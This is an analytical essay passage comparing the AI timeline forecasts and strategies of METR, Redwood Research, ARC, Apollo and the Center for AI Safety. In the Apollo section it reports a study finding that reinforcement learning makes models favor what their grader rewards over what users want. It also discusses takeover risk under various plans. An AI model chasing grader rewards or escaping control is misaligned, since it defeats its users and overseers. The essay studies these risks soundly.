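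Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found a different problem, which is that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's models are well past 30 minutes, so this problem can't explain their recent gains.

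### METR's results from November 2026

METR published an updated test on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR also asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

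METR had also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions are additive, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

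This estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year away from improving itself without people (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

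Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations are far too optimistic about real work. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on internal tasks doubled every four months, as METR's have recently, closing the gap would take about 20 months. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly, so the delay could be far longer.

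METR's work is useful even to someone with a very short timeline, because testing a model typically takes a week or two once the tasks exist. It can also challenge a company's view of its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This judgment is about particular models and doesn't show how hard METR's staff think alignment will be.

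### Ryan Greenblatt's doubts about early 2027

Redwood Research studies how developers can get useful work from AI systems they don't fully trust. Its staff have published unusually detailed forecasts, most by Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist in 2025.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published that November, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance. He took the prediction to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, as well as most scientific and office work that people can do remotely. He thought AI at least this capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

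Greenblatt tested the prediction by working backward from March 2027. For it to come true, AI would have to automate all AI research by February 2027, automate all research engineering by December 2026, and make engineers about five times as fast by September 2026. METR's trend suggested much less capable AI, with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026.

He also considered reasons why progress might outpace the trend:

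- **AI could speed up its own development.** Greenblatt thought that AI could make engineers a good deal faster before it had a large effect on the overall pace of progress.
- **Time horizons could start doubling faster.** This would have to take almost full effect within the next two doublings, which he considered unlikely.
- **Someone could make a huge breakthrough.** Breakthroughs large enough to break the trend seem to come about once a decade.

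The trend Greenblatt relied on was too slow. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours by early March 2026, and its Anthropic study suggests that AI was already speeding up progress substantially by the fall. But the models' failure to design a useful test supports his doubts, because AI can't take over research without that kind of judgment. He set July 2027 as the date by which the prediction would clearly have failed, so he may still be proved right.

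### How his forecast changed

The next table gives Greenblatt's forecasts for two milestones. Full automation means that firing every human researcher would slow AI progress by only about 5%. Parity, which is slightly easier to reach, means that a leading company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

| When he held the view | Milestone | Forecast |
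|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Full automation of AI research | About 25% within 4 years, 50% within 8 |
| Before the 2026 update | Full automation of AI research | About 15% by the end of 2028 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| April 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by the end of 2028, median of early 2031 |

Greenblatt's timeline grew longer during 2025 and then shortened to about where it had started. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), he explained that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, with horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. Instead, progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate, and several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps.

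The models of early 2026 then exceeded his expectations. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he describes giving AI agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work, almost entirely on their own. He thinks they succeeded because the work was easy to test. An AI that can write its own tests and run them repeatedly can keep correcting its mistakes, so a few bad decisions do little harm. On a difficult AI research problem that required good ideas, the AI made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week.

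Greenblatt thought AI's time horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, and only two or three times shorter on ordinary tasks inside AI companies. Naam's figures suggest a much bigger gap, although they are for newer models and assume a higher standard of reliability. If Naam is right, Greenblatt's forecast may be too early.

In the same essay, Greenblatt reports that Cotra's median for parity in AI research was early 2030, about a year before his own. He also explains that subtracting one median from another exaggerates the time between two milestones, because each milestone has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances push the later median back. His median for AI that beats top experts at remote work was about 3.5 years later than his median for parity, but he expected the actual gap to be only about 1.75 years if parity came before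 2035. A gap of 1.75 years would probably give rival states enough time to notice and respond, as the Center's deterrence proposal requires.

Greenblatt responded to faster progress by trying to automate safety research. With his setup, AI could complete fairly simple pieces of a project that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Poor judgment was the biggest obstacle, but he expected AI would soon be able to handle many weeks of well-specified safety research.

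### Plans for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt thinks the right plan depends on how willing governments and companies are to slow down. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation. Plan B assumes the US government will act to buy time, even if it has to sabotage rivals. In Plan C, a careful company is in the lead and will give up some of that lead for safety. In Plan D, the leading company's safety team can do little to slow it down.

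He and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, worked out Plan C in a roadmap they called a very rough draft. According to another writer's summary, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, they assume the company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. They concede that even if the company follows their advice, "arguably the most likely outcome" is that misaligned AI takes over.

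Greenblatt and Larsen advise the leading company to keep improving its AI until it could automate both AI research and safety research, then pause and use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. A pause at that point would produce more safety research than an earlier one because better AI would be doing the work. If AI made safety researchers ten times as productive, a six-month pause would produce five years' worth of research at the normal pace, compared with nine months' worth if it made them only 1.5 times as productive. Waiting is dangerous, though, because the company might lose control of its AI before the pause begins. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some of this risk in exchange for more time later. They might favor slowing down sooner if China's progress depended mostly on stolen American models and methods, because slowing the leader would then slow China too.

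The roadmap also includes work that looks a lot like the Center's. To make Plan A or B possible, the company would use AI to develop better ways to verify international agreements, including security features in chips, and to demonstrate the dangers to governments. Greenblatt and Larsen clearly think political will matters a great deal, but most of their advice is for a world without enough of it.

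People who agree on all this might still choose different work. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of an AI takeover is 50% under Plan C and 20% under Plan B, and that there is a 75% chance that Plan C applies. Campaigners who shifted 5 percentage points of probability from Plan C to Plan B would reduce the overall risk by 1.5 points. Researchers would achieve the same reduction by cutting the risk under Plan C from 50% to 48%. The choice depends on which of these a person is better able to do, and the answer can easily differ among people with the same timeline.

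Greenblatt has also contributed to policy discussions. His name appears with Larsen's on the cover of *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a Georgetown University workshop report on automated AI research.

### Paul Christiano's forecast

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does theoretical research on how to align AI systems. Its head, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. He later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board.

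Christiano now has one of the shortest timelines in this comparison. On November 16, 2026, speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He used "superintelligence" to mean AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of controlling it. He put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed.

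He is also worried about alignment. In Patel's summary, Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for cheating in training will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together could have better odds, and he hopes AI will find a solution as progress accelerates.

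Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being built, and its developers could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw it going wrong. Two days after the interview came out, Hendrycks also called for a pause, so the leader of a technical organization and the leader of one that had moved into politics were asking for similar things.

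If the arrival rate of superintelligence were constant, a one in three chance within a year would mean an average wait of about two and a half years. A six-month research project would then have an 82% chance of finishing before superintelligence arrived, and a one-year project would have a 67% chance. The basic chip protections that Congress may require by the end of 2027 would have about a 67% chance of coming first, but the stronger ones, due by the end of 2030 at the latest, would have only a 20% chance. Someone with this forecast would favor quick work, whether on technical research or chip protections.

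### What a short technical project can show

Apollo Research, in London, tests AI models for deception and other signs that they are pursuing goals of their own. In January 2025 its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in a personal post that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He complained that nobody had published a detailed enough plan for such a short timeline, but he did not conclude that technical work was pointless.

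In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a good example of technical work that could help even on a short timeline. They investigated a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that score well with a grader. A model might learn to do what its users want, or it might learn to get high scores from the grader. Its behavior would look the same either way as long as the grader gave high scores to what users wanted.

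The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it chose. Versions from later in the run more often chose what the grader rewarded.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model less aligned even as it becomes more capable. The study covers only one training run, and safety training might have changed the result. It also finds a problem without fixing it. But the researchers didn't need to train a frontier model from scratch, and a company could use the same method to check its next model during training.

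Apollo does some policy work too. In 2025 it published a primer on how to govern AI systems that companies use internally before release.

FAR.AI, another research nonprofit in Berkeley, is best known for showing that a Go program far stronger than any human could lose to simple but unusual tactics. It has also supported meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss AI safety. FAR.AI therefore shows that an organization can combine technical research with diplomacy, but we can't infer from this work when its staff expect dangerous AI.

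### The organizations compared

The table sets these views beside those of the Center for AI Safety.

| Organization | Timeline | Difficulty of alignment | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Greenblatt, April 2026: 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, median of early 2031 | Takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a careful company leads | Technical safeguards, with some advice on policy |
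| METR | Cotra, as of April 2026: median of early 2030 for parity in AI research | No general estimate; risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low | Tests of AI models and reviews of companies' risk reports |
| Alignment Research Center | Christiano, November 2026: about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year without a slowdown | No single current approach has better than even odds | Theoretical research; Christiano personally calls for a pause |
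| Apollo Research | Hobbhahn, January 2025: AI that replaces top researchers by 2027 is plausible | Reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader | Tests for deception, with some work on governance |
| FAR.AI | Unclear | Unclear | Research on weaknesses in AI systems, and support for international meetings |
| Center for AI Safety | Khoja, October 2025: 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Reasonable control of single systems, but probably not of a full-speed recursion | Tests and some new methods, with deterrence, chip controls and lobbying |

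All the organizations whose staff gave a timeline take seriously the possibility of dangerous AI within a few years. The Center differs from them mainly in how much political work it does.

### Whether short timelines explain the turn

In the fall of 2023, MIRI's researchers had a median date for AGI of late 2032. In February 2025, Redwood's Greenblatt gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by early 2033. The milestones differ, but the dates are nearly the same. MIRI gave up most of its alignment research, while Redwood kept working on technical safeguards, so a timeline of about this length doesn't determine what an organization will do.

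The Center is harder to compare with Redwood, because Khoja's timeline was shorter than Greenblatt's. Khoja gave AGI even odds by the end of 2028, while Greenblatt, before his 2026 revision, gave fully automated AI research only about a 15% chance by then. Some of the difference arises because they were forecasting different milestones. Still, Khoja, who had the shorter timeline, was at the organization that had turned to state strategy. This is slight evidence that timelines affect an organization's choice of strategy, and it would be stronger if Khoja had made his forecast before the turn.

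How the same people responded as their timelines shortened is more informative. Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 while working on ways to automate safety research. Christiano still leads a technical organization, but he has also called for a pause and cites the speed of progress as a main reason for concern. Shorter timelines may therefore make people more interested in delay without making them give up research. The Center's record also fits this pattern, since it took up politics and kept publishing technical papers.

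The groups also overlap in their pessimism about alignment. Greenblatt and Larsen think their own plan would probably fail, and Christiano doubts every current method of controlling superintelligence. Their statements are at least as gloomy as those in the Center's strategy paper. But unlike MIRI's leaders, they seem to think further research could still reduce the danger enough to be worth doing.

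These comparisons are seriously weakened because we chose the five organizations for having stayed with technical research. Suppose half of all groups with short timelines moved into politics. Three such groups chosen at random would all have stayed technical only 12.5% of the time, so finding that all three stayed would be some evidence that the true share was below half. But if we look only for groups that stayed, we will find them whatever the share is. A fair test would begin with every AI safety organization that existed in 2022, record what its leaders believed then, and count how many later moved into politics.

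People who lose hope in research may leave an organization, so those who remain will seem more hopeful than the original staff. People with unusual timelines may also be more likely to publish them.

The groups aren't independent either. METR began as a team within ARC, and Greenblatt thanked Cotra and METR's Megan Kinniment for comments or discussion on his essay about early 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Christiano's forecast among the reactions to METR's study of Anthropic. When these people agree about timelines, they may partly be repeating one another's evidence.

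Even a small and biased sample can refute the claim that short timelines always drive people out of technical work, because one counterexample is enough, but it can't show that short timelines have no effect. In the earlier Bayesian example, 40% of the leaders who expected alignment to be late did not turn to state strategy. If short timelines have a similarly modest influence, we should expect many people who have them to still do technical research.

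## Explanations that need no change of belief

Hendrycks and his colleagues might have gone into politics even if they had never changed their minds about when dangerous AI will arrive or how hard alignment is. Companies may have taken over much of the technical work, officials may have started to listen, or the Center may have had the right contacts and donors. Hendrycks may also have stopped trusting AI companies to adopt safety measures, which would be a change of belief, but not about timelines or the difficulty of alignment.

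These motives weaken the inference from the turn less than they seem to, because each would also move leaders who expect alignment to be late. In the earlier Bayesian example, 60% of those leaders and 40% of the others turned to state strategy, so seeing the turn raised an observer's confidence that the leaders expected late alignment from 50% to 60%. If a friendlier government added 15 percentage points to both shares, the observer's confidence would still rise to 58%. The turn would be uninformative only if both kinds of leader were equally likely to make it.

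### Companies with far more money

AI companies can spend far more on safety research than the Center can. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026. If Anthropic spent 1% of that on safety research, it would be spending about 80 times the Center's 2024 revenue. AI companies rarely publish their spending on safety research, so outsiders don't know how much of it goes to alignment.

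A small group may do more good outside alignment research if that field is already well funded. Suppose that each doubling of a field's budget brings the same benefit. An extra dollar is then worth k/S, where S is current total spending on the problem and k is proportional to the benefit of a doubling. If the world spends 50 times as much on alignment as on preparing governments for AI, an extra dollar does more good in government work unless k is over 50 times as large for alignment. A leader who reasons this way could be quite optimistic about alignment, since a well-funded field should find solutions sooner.

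This would explain the Center's extra tests of AI models in 2025, since companies can't independently test their own work. Hendrycks also thinks companies neglect some areas. According to Constantin, he said in November 2026 that the frontier labs, except Google, put few people on healthcare because their revenue comes from coding, and that some have one person on it or none. A company that assigns staff by revenue might also neglect safety research, though Hendrycks wasn't talking about that.

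The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though. In 2022 Hendrycks still considered research on honesty and power-seeking in AI models badly neglected, and the Action Fund began in July 2023, so he would have had to decide very quickly that companies were handling the problem. That same month, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new alignment team, but it disbanded the team ten months later. In March 2025 Hendrycks called companies' safety papers "performative", which suggests he thought much useful research remained undone.

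The Center has also restricted access to its compute cluster for outside researchers, who are the least likely to get computing power from a company. Neglect reasonably explains the kinds of papers the Center wrote in 2025, but it does not explain well why the Center began lobbying in 2023.

### Officials who were ready to listen

If the Center was responding to opportunity, its largest political steps should follow moments when governments or voters became more interested in AI.

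| Date | Political event | What the Center did |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | ChatGPT makes AI a public issue | Organized the extinction statement in May; the Action Fund followed in July |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Published its strategy paper six months later |
| May 2026 | US and Chinese leaders discuss AI safety in Beijing | Announced its Washington institute on June 2 |
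| November 2026 | Candidates who back AI regulation do well in the midterms | Called for a pause on November 18 |

The first and last rows fit well. Hendrycks cited the midterms and said politicians in Washington could now openly discuss ideas such as pausing AI development. He expects 2027 to be a very interesting year for regulation. He had gained another opening in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, as the chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown.

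The middle rows are less convincing. After the veto, an organization that was only following opportunity might have gone back to research, but Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote a more ambitious plan. The Beijing meeting probably came too late to prompt the Washington institute, because recruiting a former Navy officer and a former acting Secretary of Commerce to run it takes months. Much of the evidence that politics was shifting in the Center's favor also comes from the newsletter of the Center, which has an interest in encouraging its readers.

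Opportunity and timelines are also hard to separate in 2026, because progress in AI helped create the openings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* attributes Washington's new interest to the release of the powerful models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. A leader who saw those models and expected dangerous AI sooner would have acted at about the same time as one who only noticed officials' growing interest.

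Political opportunity helps explain why Hendrycks called for a pause after rejecting a voluntary moratorium in the strategy paper. He said the politics had changed, so he may have come to favor a pause because it had become possible to win one, rather than out of despair. A pause would still be hard to enforce. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who appeared on a panel with Hendrycks in November, objected that enforcement would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

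### Friends in industry and government

Hendrycks was unusually well connected for the head of a small nonprofit. In 2023 the Center's newsletter warned that xAI, a new company founded by Elon Musk, would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. According to TIME, Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company would approach safety, and this led to his job as its adviser. He expected xAI to become a leading company with or without him, and preferred to help make its systems as safe as possible. By his account, Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race".

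In November 2024 Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, then led by Alexandr Wang. Goldman (2024) noted in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that the appointment might strengthen the company's ties to the incoming Trump administration. Musk had supported Trump's campaign and had a new role in Washington, and Scale's managing director, Michael Kratsios, was reportedly working on the transition. Four months later, Hendrycks and Wang published the strategy paper with Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI and security. Few other AI safety researchers could have reached so many officials then.

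These contacts probably made the strategy paper more attractive to write, whatever Hendrycks thought about AI timelines. They explain the Center's first steps less well. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, the same month the Action Fund was formed, so Hendrycks had little time to build influence through the company before the Center's allies began to lobby. The former officials and CIA analysts at the Washington institute joined three years later and made further work with the government easier, but the Center recruited them because it had already chosen that work.

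Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher, so if the Center had done what he was best at, it would have stayed with research. He seems to have dealt with this by hiring other people for much of the political work while he kept co-writing technical papers.

### Complaints about conflicts of interest

A more cynical explanation is that Hendrycks or his partners stood to gain. During the campaign for SB 1047, critics pointed out that he had invested in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing the risks of AI models. They argued that he had a conflict of interest because the bill would have required developers to use such tools. Hendrycks responded on X that he would divest and continue as an unpaid adviser.

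The critics had identified a real conflict, and he announced the sale of his investment only after they complained. But a person who supported the bill for money would have had a strong reason to keep the investment, so selling it is evidence against that motive.

Hendrycks's advisory jobs gave him almost no financial reason to favor xAI or Scale AI. xAI paid him $1 a year and Scale AI $12, and he held no equity in either. He was still advising xAI in April 2025, a month after the strategy paper appeared, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile on a Singapore conference's website that describes the role as independent. Nominal pay doesn't remove every conflict, because an adviser may still want to keep friends and influence. Wang had a more ordinary commercial interest, since Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon and the strategy paper recommended that the United States compete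 in military AI.

None of this suggests a particular view about when AI will become dangerous. But if commercial interests had shaped the whole strategy, its proposals would probably have suited the industry better. The paper proposes closer tracking of AI chips and describes how rivals could sabotage datacenters, and an AI company would be unlikely to want either.

### Who pays for the Center

Donors could have drawn the Center into politics without changing its leaders' beliefs. This is difficult to check, because American charities don't have to name their donors publicly. One large early donor that did publish its grants was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Center about $5 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023 for general support, which left the Center free to choose between research and policy.

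If donors' priorities had changed and driven the turn, we would expect the Center to have cut technical programs that donors no longer wanted. The nearest example is its compute cluster, which new outside users can now use only if they have a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Those grants are for AI safety research, so Eric Schmidt, the philanthropist most visibly involved in the Center's state strategy, was also paying for technical work. His example gives no reason to think that donors were abandoning it.

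The Action Fund needed its own donors, and who they were and what they wanted could change this assessment. Even then, funding would not fully explain the shift, because a donor who moves money from research to lobbying presumably has beliefs about AI, and the Center's leaders still decide which donors to approach. Funding therefore weakens the inference about the leaders' beliefs only a little, and mostly because so much about it is unknown.

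### Leaving the companies

On November 18, 2026, Michael Barbaro, the journalist who moderated the panel on which Hendrycks called for a pause, said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. The best evidence of why he left is his complaint in March 2025 that competition gave companies little freedom to act differently, though we can only infer that this was his reason. Giving up the roles cost him very little money, but he lost access to people who build frontier AI, so he must have thought that access was no longer worth much or that it made it harder to criticize them.

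That same day, the Center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

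*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center added more specific charges in its announcement. The Center said Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and in February dropped the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development unilaterally.

Anthropic had defended its record two months earlier, after Coxon resigned. In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and the same scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or strengthen its safeguards. There is also a serious argument for staying in the race. Coxon, who thinks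 Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, said in Fortune (2026) that its staff believe no rival would be as careful, so they have the best chance of making very powerful AI safe.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This is evidence against the view that competition never lets a company slow down. But Hendrycks wants a pause on large training runs, and an intelligence recursion could happen inside a company before it released anything. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) had already suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

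The Center's campaign has also raised questions about its own fairness. Anthropic competes with xAI, which Hendrycks had advised and where Devin Kim, the Center's president, used to work. Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, signed the statement. The Center wrote in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition, but later wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement. The connection was easy to find, though, because the statement's website lists contact addresses at the Center. The site also says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, and that it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

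### What distrust of companies implies

People with almost any view about timelines or alignment can distrust Anthropic. The signers include Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, and Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that AGI is near. They also include Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm today's systems can do.

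Distrust of companies explains the events of November 2026 better than neglect, contacts or funding do. Hendrycks criticized how companies behave, left his advisory jobs, and called for a rule that would bind every developer. He could have done all this if he expected good alignment methods to exist in time but doubted that companies would adopt them voluntarily.

His distrust is a weaker explanation for the original turn, because he was still willing to work with companies then. He joined xAI in 2023, while the Action Fund was getting started, and joined Scale AI after companies had fought SB 1047. But he never expected companies to solve the problem alone. In 2023 he told TIME he hoped governments or international institutions would deal with competition. He also said he would have to work for another 20 years at most, because by then either AI would have automated his job or he would be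 dead. That puts the outer limit of his timeline at the time of the turn at roughly 2043. Since he already held both views, he did not need to change his beliefs about companies or dates to begin political work.

By September 2026, Hendrycks seemed to distrust the aims of some people at AI companies as well as their incentives. In *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), he warned that utilitarians there, who want to maximize total wellbeing, imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Alignment is less reassuring to someone who fears what an AI's developers intend, so that person could think alignment research highly tractable and still prefer to fund work on laws.

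But the pause Hendrycks described included technical work for the companies. He said they could keep selling access to existing models while making them more reliable and secure, closing the loopholes that let users bypass safeguards, and helping to repair critical infrastructure. Those tasks would not solve how to control a superintelligence, but he evidently still thought engineers could make AI safer if they had time and a reason to.
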